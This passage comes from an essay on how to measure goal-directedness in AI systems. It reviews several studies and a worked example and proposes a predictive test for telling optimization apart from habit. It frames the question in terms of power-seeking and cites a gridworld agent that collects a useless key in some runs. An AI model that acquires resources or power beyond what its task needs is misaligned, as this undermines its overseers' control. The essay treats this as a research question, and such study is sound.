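The device model predicts the path of the object that turns at walls much better than the agent model does, although we could describe that object as wanting to avoid walls. The agent model does better on the slow route, even though the object was far from optimal. It does badly in the last row because it assumes a single goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent model's number fell from 92.1 to 30.3, well below the device model's. Their method gives a lower probability to paths on which the goal changes, which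 distinguishes this revision from the sort it resembles, which can make any optimization model fit.

A system might also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill. To allow for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

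In one of their tasks, a language model had to measure blocks with an inaccurate ruler and then build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and that the model measures well enough on its own to reach 16.8. If its towers average only 16.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 67 percent.

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025 didn't make full use of their skills, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging them helped only somewhat. A model that stops measuring early behaves more like a satisficer than a maximizer, and a satisficer may have little reason to seek power. Developers have since released far more capable agents, which may use their skills more fully.

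Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse running toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese at all or just relief from hunger, and its path fits all three. They conclude that researchers are measuring only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly starts from the idea that a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can separate agents from other systems even in principle.

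These critics are probably right that behavior alone can't identify a unique goal. But once an observer has written down two models, they can't choose which one better predicts the next hundred moves.

### Telling fact from habit

We have good reason to call optimization a fact about a system if an optimization model predicts the system's behavior better than the best available model without optimization. We should state the optimization model's objective, options and constraints before seeing the results, and the comparison should include situations where the two models predict different behavior. Schoemaker's question of whether optimality belongs to nature or to the scientist can then have different answers for different systems.

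The test is hard to pass. For example, if people buy fewer apples when the price rises, that doesn't favor an optimizing consumer over Becker's random one. For power-seeking, the most useful predictions are about when a system will leave a resource alone, because a simple habit of taking things predicts the rest equally well.

An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, had to find its way across a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in all 100 runs. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Most of its wrong moves in the grids without a door were toward the key.

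Suppose we had predicted beforehand that the agent would take the key only when it was useful, with mistakes in 5 percent of runs. The log probability of these results would be about −60. If the agent instead had a habit of taking keys equally often in both kinds of grid, the log probability would be about −136 at best. So the optimization model fits the results much better, even though it underestimates how often the agent picks up a useless key.

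Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs to decode the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help distinguish an agent that has no goal from one that is wrong about where the goal is.

A habit of taking keys everywhere is a weak alternative to optimization as an explanation of a language model's behavior, because its training text probably described many locked doors. A model that imitated that text would tend to pick up a key when it saw a door and leave it when it didn't, just as an optimizer would. Researchers could distinguish imitation from optimization by adding a locked door that isn't in the way, because an imitator should often get the key anyway, while an optimizer should ignore it.
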